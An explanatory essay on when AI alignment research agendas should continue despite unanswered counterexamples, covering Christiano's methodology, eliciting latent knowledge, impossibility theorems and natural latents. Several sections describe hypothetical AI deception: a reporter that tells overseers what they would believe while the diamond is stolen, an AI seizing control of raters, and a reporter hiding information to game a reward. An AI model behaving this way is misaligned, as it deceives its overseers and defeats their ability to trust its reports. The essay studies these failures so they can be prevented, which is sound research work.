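# When an AI alignment research agenda should continue despite an unanswered counterexample

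## How alignment researchers use counterexamples

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, including systems more capable than the people who oversee them. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) describes its aim as developing techniques that keep AI systems from causing harm. Much of the work is organised into agendas, which are research programmes that a group pursues over years, each with a stated goal and a proposed method for reaching it. The method often begins as a constructive sketch, an outline that would reach the goal if someone could fill in certain unproved steps.

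*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives a sketch of this kind with a deliberately silly example. Suppose the most efficient way to train a very intelligent system is to reward it for baking delicious cakes. A system trained directly on people's ratings might seize control of the raters to guarantee itself top marks forever. The plan is meant to get the system's skill without that danger. Developers first search for instructions that would let a person with AI assistants bake equally good cakes. The instructions may be opaque ("run this physics simulation"), so developers also need a way to translate the contents of the simulation into things people care about, such as whether anyone in it is alive. The assisted person then uses the translation to score predicted futures by a cautious rule, roughly to keep people safe and leave the large questions to later generations.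 Finally, developers train a new system on those scores. The report offers no working method for the translation step, which Christiano, Cotra and Xu thought was much of the difficulty of the whole plan.

Researchers usually discover that a step is missing by finding a counterexample, a specific case in which a proposed method fails or a claimed statement is false. In alignment, the case is often hypothetical because the method has to work for systems more capable than any researchers can test it on. Christiano and his co-authors worried that a method that works on human-level AI could break down soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to develop another. Researchers also use hypothetical cases because they can think through many training strategies in the time it takes to implement one.

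How much a counterexample matters depends on what the method has to do. Dung and Mai observe that every alignment technique has failure modes, and that the field increasingly responds with defence in depth, which combines several techniques so that some can fail while others still work. Under that approach, researchers expect counterexamples to individual techniques and need to find out whether the same case also defeats the others. Christiano has worked to a much stricter standard.

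### Propose, break, revise

Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the nonprofit that published the 2021 report. Earlier that year, he explained his approach in *My research methodology* (2021). He calls an AI egregiously misaligned if it strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. He looks for training algorithms for which nobody can tell a plausible story of how they would lead to egregious misalignment. The algorithm must also be competitive, meaning that it doesn't need much more computation or perform much worse than the unsafe alternative.

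Christiano alternates between proposing an algorithm and thinking of a way it could fail. One plausible failure story is enough to rule an algorithm out. If a family of algorithms has no known failure, he looks for a story that rules out the whole family. If he can't find one, he makes the algorithm more concrete, because detail makes failures easier to see. When every algorithm seems to fail, he works out the failure stories in more detail to check whether any contradicts something known about the world. Sometimes he adds an explicit assumption that excludes a story. If the stories hold up and he can't think of a new algorithm, he tries to merge them into a single account of why alignment might be impossible, which he also counts as success.

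"Plausible" is a low bar, but a failure story can still fall short of it. One of Christiano's examples concerns imitative generalisation, a proposal to search among models of the world that people can understand for the one that best helps them predict data. In his failure story, the best model simulates the world atom by atom and reads the data off the simulation, so it never needs to represent people or cameras. This turned out to be incoherent, since a computer cannot run a detailed atomic simulation of a world that includes that same computer. Christiano repaired the story by noting that the model only needs to use concepts that are lower-level than human ones, or merely alien to them, for the original difficulty to return. He then went back to improving or replacing the algorithm.

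He put the chance of finding a strategy that survives this treatment at 25–50%, and attributed the figure to "a soup of optimistic intuitions". One is that worst-case alignment is like problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, which he thinks people surprisingly often manage either to solve or to understand why they can't.

### Terms from theoretical computer science

Much of the debate about counterexamples uses that comparison. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, the length of its input. When n = 100, an algorithm that takes n³ steps needs a million steps, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰, too many for any computer to complete.

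A worst-case guarantee covers every input, while an average-case guarantee covers most inputs drawn from a stated distribution. With a naive rule for dividing the list, the sorting method quicksort takes on the order of n log n steps on a typical shuffled list of n items, but on the order of n² steps on a list already in order. Whether the slower case counts as a defect depends on which lists people use it to sort.

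An oracle is a black box that answers an algorithm's query in one step. Theorists use oracles to study what would follow if an algorithm could get the answer to some subproblem without computing it. A hardness assumption is an unproved statement that no efficient algorithm solves a certain problem, such as factoring large numbers. Most of modern cryptography depends on such assumptions.

In an interactive proof, a verifier with limited computing power exchanges messages with a far more powerful prover that it has no reason to trust. An honest prover can convince the verifier of any true statement the protocol covers, while a dishonest prover has only a small chance of getting a false statement accepted, whatever its strategy.

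Theorists looking for an algorithm's worst case can specify it completely. Christiano's example is a graph made of two dense clusters with two edges between them, and anyone can list its vertices and check what an algorithm does on it. Alignment researchers' counterexamples are stories about the world, which nobody can specify so completely. Christiano concedes this but calls it mostly a difference of degree. He cites early cryptographers, who began with informal stories about how someone might learn something about a secret and only gradually arrived at formal definitions of security. The precedent is fair, but Christiano and colleagues did not expect a formal definition of their own problem until someone had solved it. Until then, they relied on human judgment to assess each counterexample.

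### One round: the vault and the human simulator

The translation step in the cake plan is an example of what the 2021 report calls eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which means getting a model to report facts that its predictions depend on but its overseers cannot see. The report studies the problem in a toy setting where an AI guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Part of the AI is a predictor, which takes camera footage and a candidate sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted footage, and the AI carries out the sequence with the best expected rating.

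Some sequences of actions are too complicated for anyone to follow. Such a sequence might swap the diamond for a fake or feed the camera a false picture, and the predicted footage would still look perfect. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor must account for the tampering somewhere in its computation. If people could get that information from the predictor, they could reject the plan.

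The report treats research on this problem as a game between a "builder", who proposes training strategies, and a "breaker", who looks for cases that defeat them. The builder first proposes adding a second output to the predictor, called the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in words. People train the reporter on easy cases, where a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious, and hope it still answers truthfully in hard ones.

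The breaker then specifies how the parties think. Suppose the predictor and the human both reason with Bayes nets, which are networks of variables with arrows showing which depends on which, and suppose the two nets differ. The predictor's net might have a variable for what occupies each point in space, while the human's has a single variable for where the diamond is. At least two reporters would then fit the training data:

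- The *direct translator* converts the predictor's variables into the human's variables and answers from those.
- The *human simulator* looks only at the actions and the footage, works out what a person would believe after seeing them, and gives that as its answer.

If people label every training question correctly, the two reporters give identical answers with zero error, so the data give no reason to prefer either. If people mislabel a fraction ε of the questions, a direct translator with an accurate predictor has error ε, because it gives the true answer where the label is wrong. The human simulator reproduces the mistakes and still has zero error, so imperfect labels favour it. Once the vault's AI finds a trick that no person would notice, the direct translator answers no when asked whether the diamond is still there, while the human simulator answers yes.

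The breaker has to show that the model understands the question, that its answer is unambiguously false, and that the model in some recognisable sense knows the answer is false. The human simulator meets all three conditions. The builder may still object that the scenario is unrealistic because no neural network is a tidy Bayes net. Christiano and colleagues reply that a network could plausibly reason like one some of the time, and that a worst-case strategy must still work if it does, however unlikely that may be. They claim only that nothing in the strategy prevents training from producing the human simulator, not that training would produce it.

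The builder then proposes that the person operating the vault write the labels, since someone who planned a trick knows about it when an onlooker may not. The breaker answers with a reporter that makes the best inferences available in human concepts. It checks for every trick a person could have devised and matches the operator's labels, but misses an attack based on transistor physics that no human knows. Next, the builder gives the operator AI assistants that do science on people's behalf. But ordinary training may learn such physics with far less computation than any process that also explains it. If so, the assistants cannot keep up within a competitive computing budget. The builder then has people adopt whichever model of the world predicts best, but that model may have no variable for "diamond".

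Further strategies in the report add penalties meant to favour an honest reporter, but none of them works in the worst case either. Still, the authors finished more hopeful than they had started. At first they thought the core difficulty was finding *any* training objective that preferred the direct translator. By the end, several of their techniques could handle the simplest version of the human simulator, and they were no longer sure whether there was a fundamental difficulty. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution was possible and a 25% chance of major progress within a year.

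ARC then invited the public to submit proposals. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (2022), it received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, including 32 prizes for entries that got past every counterexample published so far. ARC grouped the main families of proposals by the new counterexample that defeated each. One popular idea was to reward the reporter when a separate AI found its answers useful, on the theory that honest answers carry information in an especially usable form. A dishonest reporter could still earn the reward by hiding information in its choice of phrasing. Entrants then restricted the phrasing and required answers to be consistent with one another, but ARC replied that the reporter could hide information in details of the world that the footage leaves open. This counterexample defeated the revised proposals, though ARC acknowledged that it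 needed a substantive extra pessimistic assumption.

### How much a failure story should count

Buck Shlegeris (2021) argues in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* that alignment researchers often confuse different reasons for assuming the worst. One reason is that something intelligent may be searching for flaws in a method, in which case a rare flaw is about as bad as a common one because the search will find it. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains a neural network by repeatedly adjusting it to reduce its error, does not search for flaws, so if half the models it might produce were safe, the chance of getting a safe one would be about half. Cryptographers have a different reason. They assume an eavesdropper on every message because a scheme that works under that assumption also works when nobody is listening.

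More than one of these reasons applies to the human simulator, a reporter that only repeats what people would believe. No adversary is involved when training selects a reporter, so the existence of a bad reporter doesn't show how likely training is to select it. But once the vault's AI searches for plans that people will rate highly, with a human simulator as the reporter, the search acts as an adversary and will tend to find plans that fool them. Christiano's strictness about the training stage therefore has to rest on the cryptographers' reason, the value of a solution that works whatever the facts turn out to be. Anyone who doesn't find that reason compelling will want to know how often training produces human simulators.

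In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* (2022), the alignment researcher Abram Demski lets the builder argue for a merely probable conclusion, provided that the assumptions are explicit. A counterexample then counts according to its probability. He prefers to see the game as cooperative, with the builder and the breaker exploring the same problem and each guarding against a different kind of error. Suppose the builder's argument needs at least one of several coins to land heads, and the breaker points out that they might all land tails. With ten coins the chance of that is 1 in 1,024, which may be far too high if the result is a catastrophe. With a billion coins the chance is small enough to ignore.

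Demski adds that one improbable story may be a sign of many more like it. A hundred independent failure stories with a probability of 0.1% each give nearly a 10% chance that at least one comes true. Estimating probabilities is better than arguing about whether a story is "far-fetched", although the probabilities are rough. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* lists three ways training might go catastrophically wrong, with early 2024 estimates of 5–10%, 10–15% and 20–25%. These are one researcher's judgments, and there are no observed frequencies to check them against.

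Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, objected in the comments on Demski's essay that the game does damage even when everyone plays in good faith. Each time researchers accept a breaker's story, they condition on one more speculative danger, until they are considering only a narrow and contorted set of solutions. His example was an AI that developers reward for approaching a diamond. A breaker would typically object that the AI might learn to care about the reward process instead. Turner conjectured that a network that had just been trained by imitation would not yet model its own training in any detail, so early rewards would become tied to its concept of a diamond and it would never begin to care about the reward process. He thought that researchers should find out when this holds before discarding the simple method.

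Demski answered that the builder is free to make that argument, and that Turner was describing a bad habit among players. Turner largely accepted the distinction and said he was complaining about how he remembered people playing the game. The habit still matters, because if researchers tend to treat every counterexample as decisive, they will abandon some agendas too early, whatever the rules allow.

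### Productive mistakes and unsolvable problems

Another defence of flawed proposals draws on the history of science. In *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers*, Shimi (2022) wrote that he would not bet on any current alignment proposal but thought the field was making progress. Copernicus's system, for example, did not at first predict observations as well as Ptolemy's. The mathematician Yutaka Taniyama had, according to his friend Goro Shimura, a gift for making mistakes "mostly in the right direction", and the conjecture named after them both later led to a proof of Fermat's last theorem. Shimi disagreed with ELK's constraints and with each of its proposed solutions, but valued it for pushing people either to solve the problem or to say why they could not.

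Commenters on *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers* raised two good objections. The first was that many ideas that looked like garbage really were garbage, and histories of science seldom count them. A discarded idea that later proves useful for something else also doesn't help people who need to solve this particular problem. The second objection was that some problems have no solution. No formula in radicals solves the general equation of the fifth degree, and no distributed database can guarantee consistency, availability and tolerance of network failures at the same time. A field that assumes its problem is solvable may keep working on something it should drop, so at least a few people should be trying to prove alignment impossible. The commenter said Shimi was open to that work.

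Remmelt Ellen (2023) raises the same worry in *The Control Problem*. Powered flight once looked impossible but was only hard, while the perpetual motion machine really was impossible, and the historical record alone does not show which of them safe control of advanced AI resembles. A later post, *What do you mean with alignment is solvable in principle* (2025), complains that researchers typically assert solvability in a single sentence, sometimes with a loose analogy. The complaint is fair, but a similar one applies to the critics. The impossibility results they cite are theorems about precisely stated problems, and another commenter on Shimi's essay pointed out that no such theorem rules out the agendas Shimi had listed. Neither the list of triumphs nor the list of impossibilities shows how often unpromising ideas succeed.

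### From stories to experiments

Some researchers would rather test failure stories experimentally. EleutherAI, a research group that studies language models, describes one such project in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. To test the human-simulator story, researchers could train a reporter on questions that people answer correctly, then ask it questions that people reliably get wrong and see whether it repeats their errors. Turner wanted to test his diamond example in a similar way, using interpretability tools to identify the concepts behind a network's decisions and then watching which of them reward strengthens.

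If the reporter did repeat people's errors, the counterexample would no longer be hypothetical, at least for that model and training method. It would be harder to draw conclusions from a reporter that didn't repeat them. Demski doubted that anyone can generalise with much confidence from today's networks to far more capable ones, and he suspected that a large enough network would already contain the beginnings of both the wanted and the unwanted behaviour. Christiano favoured pen-and-paper theory, but he thought there was about a 50% chance that no big theoretical insight was coming and that only empirical work would matter. He wanted both kinds of work to continue in parallel.

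### The question in exact form

In the comments on *My research methodology*, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah asked Christiano how to tell when a failure story is compelling enough to go back to looking for a new algorithm. Shah was thinking of iterated amplification, an earlier proposal of Christiano's. In it, a person uses copies of the current AI to help answer questions too hard for the person alone, and those answers train the next AI. Years before, people had raised the hard case of translating between two languages with helpers who each know only one. Christiano replied that he had probably always had a story about how iterated amplification might fail, but until mid-2017 he still thought that something like it might work without too many big changes.

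The researcher with the strictest rule spent years on a proposal that had already failed it. This was consistent with the rule, which identifies methods that are not yet solutions but doesn't determine what to work on next.

Suppose a group has a goal and a constructive sketch with a step missing, and someone has found a counterexample that defeats every way the group knows of filling in the step. The group accepts the counterexample but has no answer to it, which makes it a *standing counterexample*. Nobody has proved that the step is impossible, and the rest of the sketch still looks attractive. Researchers on AI debate reached this point with arguments whose flaw neither debater can efficiently locate, and ARC reached it again after ELK, in its search for mechanistic explanations of neural networks. The group then has to decide whether some version of the missing step is likely enough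 to escape the counterexample to justify another year on this agenda instead of a different one.

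## What a counterexample rules out

A group with a standing counterexample needs to know which part of its agenda the case has damaged. The goal is usually informal, such as getting a model to report what it knows. A specification turns the goal into requirements exact enough to prove things about. To meet them, researchers choose a class of techniques and, within it, a particular construction. They then make some assumptions and try to prove that the construction works if the assumptions are true. An objection to each part leaves something different standing:

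| Target | What a sound objection shows | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| One proof | The argument has a gap | The statement, which may still be true |
| One assumption | The assumption is false | The reasoning from it, which may apply somewhere else |
| One construction | This method fails | Every method without the same fault |
| A class of techniques | All methods of one kind fail | Methods of other kinds |
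| The specification | No method meets these requirements in this model | Other requirements or models that still serve the goal |
| The goal | Nobody can achieve it in any acceptable form | By-products of the work |

It isn't always clear how much a counterexample rules out. ELK's human simulator ruled out the training strategies it defeated, but Christiano and colleagues could not settle whether it also ruled out every strategy that trains a reporter on people's answers.

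Theorists can sometimes settle that kind of question with a proof. A barrier rules out a class of techniques, as oracle results do for some methods of proof in complexity theory. An impossibility theorem rules out a specification, such as the strongest definition of program obfuscation (scrambling code so that people can run it but learn nothing more from it). Refuting an informal goal also takes an argument that every acceptable version of the goal would fail in the same way, which people who cite impossibility theorems against an agenda often leave out.

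### Euler's formula and the picture-frame

Researchers also have a choice of replies to a counterexample. Imre Lakatos (1963), in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, presented the main ones as an argument in an imaginary classroom, with the real history in the footnotes. The class has noticed that for a polyhedron, a solid with flat faces, the number of vertices minus the number of edges plus the number of faces seems always to be 2. A cube has 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The teacher offers a proof that goes back to the mathematician Augustin-Louis Cauchy:

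1. Imagine that the solid is hollow and made of rubber. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat. One face has gone, so V − E + F should now be 1. For the cube it is 8 − 12 + 5.
2. Draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the sum stays the same. The cube now has 8 − 17 + 10.
3. Take the triangles away one at a time. Each removal takes a face and an edge, or a face, two edges and a vertex, so again the sum stays the same. The last triangle has 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, so the original solid had 2.

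A pupil objects to the third step. Taking a triangle from the middle of the cube's flattened network removes a face but no edges or vertices. The formula is still true of the cube, so the objection damages only the proof. Lakatos calls such a case a local counterexample, and he calls a case that refutes the conjecture itself a global counterexample. The teacher replies that triangles should be taken only from the boundary. The pupil then finds an order in which taking the eighth of the cube's ten triangles removes two edges but no vertex, leaving two separate triangles. The teacher now claims only that *some* suitable order exists, and another pupil complains that nobody has said how to find it.

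At that point the class has a constructive sketch with a step missing. According to Lakatos, Euler noticed a fault of this kind in one of his own proofs and abandoned it. The mathematician Simon Lhuilier later repaired the proof with what he called a "trifling observation".

The picture-frame is more serious because it refutes the formula as well as the proof. A frame made of four mitred strips has 16 vertices, 32 edges and 16 faces, so its sum is 0. One pupil wants to give up and try something completely different. Another says the frame is not a real polyhedron. He says that through any point in space there is a plane that cuts a real polyhedron in a single polygon, whereas every plane through a point in the frame's hole cuts the frame in two polygons. Lakatos calls this monster-barring. Ernest de Jonquières actually proposed this definition in 1890 to save the formula. The definition also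 excludes some dented solids that have no hole and obey the formula.

In *Proofs and Refutations (II)*, a third pupil accepts the exceptions and restricts the claim. He first excludes solids with cavities or tunnels, then has to exclude more when the teacher reminds him of two tetrahedra joined at an edge. Tired of adding to the list, he limits the claim to convex solids, which have no dents or holes. The new claim is much safer, but it leaves out many solids for which the formula is true, and Cauchy's proof never uses convexity.

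The teacher instead looks for the step that the frame breaks, which Lakatos calls the guilty lemma. A rubber frame with one face removed still won't lie flat, because it inflates into a ring and not a ball. The first step therefore fails, and the teacher restricts the formula to solids that lie flat once a face is removed. A pupil answers with a small cube sitting on top of a larger one. This solid meets the new condition, but its sum is 16 − 24 + 11 = 3. The face around the base of the small cube is a ring, and one diagonal drawn across a ring doesn't split it in two, so the second step fails too. The teacher adds the condition that a diagonal must split any face it crosses.

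Alignment researchers can make any of these replies. They could define honesty so that a human simulator counts as honest, but the vault's owner would still lose the diamond. They could promise honest answers only where people can check them, which might be true but leaves out the cases people wanted the method for. Finding the guilty lemma is more useful because it gives them something to investigate. In ELK, the direct translator is hard to single out partly because the predictor and the human may use different concepts, so researchers can ask when two models' concepts must correspond.

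Lakatos's example is favourable because the formula turned out to pick out something important. *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009) identifies this as the polyhedra that can deform into a sphere, but objects to Lakatos's view that proofs and refutations bring about such changes in mathematics. One famous repair also can't show how often a guilty lemma can be repaired.

### An impossibility theorem, condition by condition

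The best-known theorem about agreement between computers shows how much can survive a proof of impossibility. Several computers, or processes, each start with a bit and must agree on one bit between them, for instance whether to save or discard a database transaction. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985), in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, proved that no protocol can guarantee this under the following conditions:

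- There is no limit on how long a message may take or how slowly a process may run.
- Processes have no synchronised clocks, so they cannot use time-outs.
- No process can tell whether another has stopped or is merely slow.
- Processes are deterministic, so a process's state and the message it receives fix what it does next.
- One process may stop for good at any moment, without warning.
- Processes that decide must all choose the same bit and cannot change it later. Both bits must be possible outcomes, which excludes a protocol that always answers 0.
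- Every run must reach a decision, provided that at most one process stops and that every message to a working process arrives.

The theorem's other assumptions make the task easier. The network delivers every message correctly and exactly once, a faulty process stops but never sends false messages, memory is unlimited, and only one process has to reach a decision. These assumptions make the theorem stronger, because a protocol that fails under them would also fail on a less reliable network.

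To prove it, Fischer and his co-authors look at states from which both outcomes are still possible. At least one starting state must be like this. If the starting bits always fixed the outcome, then changing them one process at a time, from a set that leads to 0 to a set that leads to 1, would at some point flip the result by changing a single process's bit. But that process might stop before it sends anything. The others would then have to decide without it, and a bit they never received can't change their decision.

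Next, they show that the system can always deliver any waiting message, perhaps after some other steps, and still be undecided. If it couldn't, there would be a moment when one process's next step settled the outcome. Suppose that process pauses. The others can't distinguish the pause from a crash, so they must eventually decide without it. Yet when it resumes, its steps could still lead to either outcome, which is a contradiction. Repeating this argument gives a run in which every message arrives, every process keeps working and no process ever decides. The protocol fails in this run, even though nothing crashes, because it has to allow for a crash.

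*Another Advantage of Free Choice* (Ben-Or, 1983) avoids the impossibility result by dropping determinism. Its protocol tolerates up to t crashes among N processes, provided t is less than N/2. In each round, every process broadcasts its current bit and waits for N − t such messages. If more than N/2 of them carry the same bit, it announces that bit as the majority, and otherwise it sends a blank. Two different bits can't both have a majority, so announcements never conflict. Each process then waits for N − t of these second messages. It decides on the announced bit if more than t of them are announcements, adopts that bit for the next round if at least one is, and flips a coin to choose its next bit if none are.

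If any process decides, the others can have missed at most t announcements, so each sees at least one. They then adopt the same bit and decide in the next round. If no process decides, there is always some chance that the coins bring everyone to the same bit. The probability that the processes continue forever is therefore zero, even when an adversary who knows everything about the system chooses the order of events.

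An endless run is still possible, because the coins could in principle fall badly forever. If Ben-Or had required *every* run to finish, someone could have fixed the coin flips in advance, which would make the protocol deterministic, and the theorem would apply again. Randomness therefore helps only when the requirement is weakened slightly, to a decision with probability 1. Users lose very little certainty, but they may have to wait a long time, because the expected number of rounds can be exponential. It stays constant if the number of faulty processes grows no faster than the square root of N. The protocol was also in textbooks long before *The correctness proof of Ben-Or's randomized consensus algorithm* (Aguilera and Toueg, 2012) supplied the missing proof. A sound construction can go without a complete published proof for decades, although its users take a risk in the meantime.

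*Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) changed the timing condition instead. In one version of its model, message delays and differences in speed have limits, but nobody knows them in advance. A process that waits longer and longer before giving up on another will eventually wait long enough. The distributed computing conference DISC (2007) awarded this work the Dijkstra Prize partly for showing that a system can always prevent its processes from disagreeing and still make progress whenever the network is stable. Engineers gave up only the guarantee of progress while the network is unstable.

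*Randomized Protocols for Asynchronous Consensus*, a survey of the field, lists failure detectors and stronger synchronisation mechanisms as other ways around the impossibility result, besides randomness and timing assumptions. Dolev, Dwork and Stockmeyer, in *On the Minimal Synchronism Needed for Distributed Consensus*, varied the synchrony conditions to find out which ones mattered. Some conditions are less useful to drop than others. Fischer and colleagues gave a deterministic protocol that works if a majority of processes are alive at the start and none dies during the run, but real machines do die mid-run.

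None of this work contradicts the theorem, and the original paper's conclusion suggested better timing models and weaker requirements. The paper stated every condition, so later researchers knew exactly what they could change. A failure story in alignment seldom comes with such a list, so somebody has to work out which of its features are essential before anyone can look for a way around it.

Nancy Lynch, who worked on both the theorem and partial synchrony, has said that on such problems she and her colleagues would look for an algorithm until they got stuck, then for an impossibility proof until they got stuck on that, and so on. She warned against working only on impossibility, because the task may turn out to be possible. The place where an impossibility proof breaks down may also suggest an algorithm. Christiano's alternation between algorithms and failure stories is similar. He expected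 that if researchers ever found an algorithm with no known failure story, they would switch to trying to explain why no such story exists.

### A refuted theorem about shared concepts

*Natural Latents* (John Wentworth and David Lorell, 2025) examines when two models' concepts must correspond. Suppose two agents make the same predictions about what they can observe but explain the observations with different hidden, or latent, variables. The paper gives conditions under which one agent's latent variables are guaranteed to be a function of the other's. It calls a variable that meets these conditions a natural latent.

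Alfred Harwood, who worked on the theory with Jeremy Gillen, illustrates natural latents with a coin of unknown bias, tossed in two batches of 200. Someone who knows the bias learns nothing more about the second batch from seeing the first, which is the mediation condition. Either batch alone is enough to estimate the bias, which is the redundancy condition. The bias meets both conditions approximately. Nobody can determine its exact value from 200 tosses, but they can usually tell whether it is above or below one half. Each batch almost completely determines this coarser variable, so it is close to a *deterministic* natural latent, while the exact bias is only a *stochastic* one.

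Deterministic latents give cleaner guarantees of translation, and stochastic ones cover more cases. Wentworth and Lorell wanted to prove that wherever an approximate stochastic latent exists, a deterministic one that is nearly as good also exists. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, published in August 2025, was one step towards this. It starts with a latent variable that two observables, X₁ and X₂, each reveal to within an error ε, and replaces it with a fresh sample drawn using X₂ alone. The theorem stated that the new variable's redundancy error would be at most 9ε.

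They measured error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(P/Q) under a distribution P, where Q is the distribution standing in for P. Unlike a distance, the KL divergence from P to Q can be larger than the sum of the divergences from P to a third distribution and from that distribution to Q. They got around this in three steps. First, they showed how to scale all the errors down together, so that they only had to prove the result for tiny errors. Second, they replaced the KL divergence with an approximation that behaves like a squared distance when two distributions are close. Third, they connected the two distributions by three short moves, each of length at most about √ε. The total length is therefore at most about 3√ε, and its square is at most about 9ε.

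In October, Gillen and Harwood found that the second step was wrong. The approximation needs the ratio of the two probabilities to be close to 1, and scaling doesn't change the ratio. Dividing 0.1 and 0.3 by a thousand gives 0.0001 and 0.0003, which differ by very little, but the second is still three times the first. Gillen and Harwood also had a numerical case in which the error grew more than tenfold, so the theorem was false. Later cases showed that the error could grow without limit, so replacing 9 with a larger constant would not have made the theorem true.

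Both pairs of researchers distrusted the evidence at first. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar violations before and put them down to numerical error. One of the critics spent a full day looking for a bug in the code, and the pair then switched to symbolic algebra software to make sure. Soon after seeing the refutation, Wentworth and Lorell were more than 80% confident that it was "a fundamental and fatal flaw for a pretty big chunk of our theory".

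They tried to isolate what made the counterexamples work and looked for a different measure of error. One general conjecture they hoped to use failed Lorell's numerical tests almost immediately, although they proved a narrower version. On 31 October, about two weeks after the refutation, Lorell posted *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each of two distributions with their average, and its square root is a true distance, so the short moves can be added up without approximation. If the original redundancy errors are ε₁ and ε₂, the new one is at most (2√ε₁ + √ε₂)². When both are ε, the bound is 9ε, as in the refuted theorem. The new theorem also bounds the mediation error, which the old one did not.

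The counterexample invalidated one proof and one statement, but not the idea of adding up short moves. The repair replaces KL divergence with Jensen–Shannon divergence, which has a drawback. KL divergence measures how much worse the wrong model is at predicting or compressing data, and a commenter on Lorell's post argued that we should expect minds to keep exactly this gap small. Jensen–Shannon divergence can be tiny when KL divergence is infinite, for example if a model gives zero probability to something that happens one time in a thousand. Lorell was not sure whether the whole theory should switch to the new measure.

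The larger conjecture about deterministic latents remained unproved after the refutation. Harwood and Gillen kept working on it, and in the families of distributions they tested, the best deterministic latent had at most about twice the error of the best stochastic one. That is encouraging, but the refuted theorem also came with numerical results that seemed to support it.

### Lower bounds on agreeing about values

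In the natural latents case, the objection was to a proof and a supporting theorem. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) addresses something much closer to the goal. In Nayebi's model, N agents, some human and some AI, exchange messages about M objectives. Each objective assigns a score between 0 and 1 to every possible state of a task. The agents succeed if, with high probability, their expected scores on every objective end up within ε of one another. They can start with different beliefs, and the main bound allows them unlimited computing power.

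Nayebi proves that for some objectives and starting beliefs, any protocol must exchange at least on the order of MN² log(1/ε) bits, where M is the number of objectives and N is the number of agents. Doubling the number of agents therefore quadruples the bound. For a narrower class of protocols, in which no single message can shift beliefs too sharply, the bound also grows with D, the number of states. For a task described by 100 yes-or-no facts, D is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

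Nayebi concludes from this that encoding "all human values" is inherently intractable. The theorem supports a more limited conclusion, because it is about the worst case and human values may have structure that reduces the communication needed for agreement. Growth in proportion to M is also not impractical unless M is enormous, for instance if people need a separate objective for almost every state of the world. The proof doesn't show whether they do. Nayebi also gives a protocol that always reaches agreement in the model, using a number of messages that grows in proportion to D and polynomially in the other quantities.

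Nayebi correctly argues that the bound applies at whatever stage a model acquires the bits, including pretraining. But a model already absorbs something like 10¹⁵ bits of text in pretraining, and bits from existing text may be far easier to obtain than bits that people supply by judging the model's behaviour.

Agreement on a short list of objectives is clearly still possible, and Nayebi builds on this in a companion paper on corrigibility, the property of letting people correct an AI or switch it off. The paper gives the agent five objectives in strict order of priority: deferring to the human, preserving the off switch, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and, last, doing its task. Success at the task can't make up for a loss on a higher objective, whereas with a single combined score, a large enough task reward could outweigh preserving the off switch. Nayebi proves that an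 agent that follows this order is corrigible in a formal game about an off switch, and gives an upper bound on the probability of failure over many steps when the agent learns or plans imperfectly.

With only five objectives, the length of the list is no longer a problem, but the number of states still is. Nayebi therefore recommends testing the situations where a mistake would be most dangerous instead of trying to cover everything.

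A critic raised a different problem with the strict ordering. An agent that can always make its first objective slightly more certain may never pursue the second. Nayebi replied that the four safety objectives are checks on the next action, not quantities to improve indefinitely, so an agent can satisfy the first by waiting for approval. The critic accepted that the formal agent behaves this way, but saw no easy way to make a real AI so short-sighted about its safety objectives. Nayebi also considers it an open question how cheaply developers could apply the scheme to current language models.

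## Weakening the goal: program obfuscation

An impossibility theorem also ruled out the original goal of program obfuscation, and cryptographers spent the next nineteen years reaching a weaker one. An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it does the same job but nobody can understand it. A company could use one to sell software that relies on a secret factoring algorithm without revealing the algorithm. When Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed public-key encryption in the 1970s, they had no example of it, but they suggested that obfuscation might supply one. Someone could obfuscate an ordinary encryption program and publish it, so that anyone could encrypt a message but nobody could work out from the program how to decrypt it.

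### A program that gives itself away

Seven researchers published the impossibility theorem in 2001. In the full version of their paper, Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, require three things of an obfuscator O:

- For every program P, the obfuscated program O(P) computes the same function as P.
- O(P) is at most polynomially larger and slower than P.
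- Anything that an efficient algorithm can compute from O(P), another efficient algorithm can compute with only an oracle for P, which means choosing inputs and seeing the outputs.

The last condition is the *virtual black-box* property. Barak and his co-authors used a very weak form, in which the attacker only has to output a single bit. For every efficient attacker A, there must be an efficient simulator S that has access only to the oracle, such that the probabilities of A and S outputting 1 differ by a negligible amount. They chose this form because proving it impossible also rules out every stronger form.

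The counterexample is a program with two random secrets, α and β, each a string of k bits. It has two modes. In the first, it takes a string and returns β if the string is α, and k zeros otherwise. In the second, it takes another program as input, runs that program on α, and returns 1 if the result is β, and 0 otherwise.

Anyone who has a copy of this program, however scrambled, can give the copy's first mode to its second mode as input, and the output is always 1. Someone with only oracle access has no code to use as input. To get anything but zeros from the first mode, they would have to guess α, and when k = 100 each guess has a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of being right. Getting a 1 from the second mode is no easier without knowing the secrets. They therefore can't distinguish the program from a version whose first mode always returns zeros. Someone with the code can, because that version almost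 certainly returns 0 when its first mode is given to its second.

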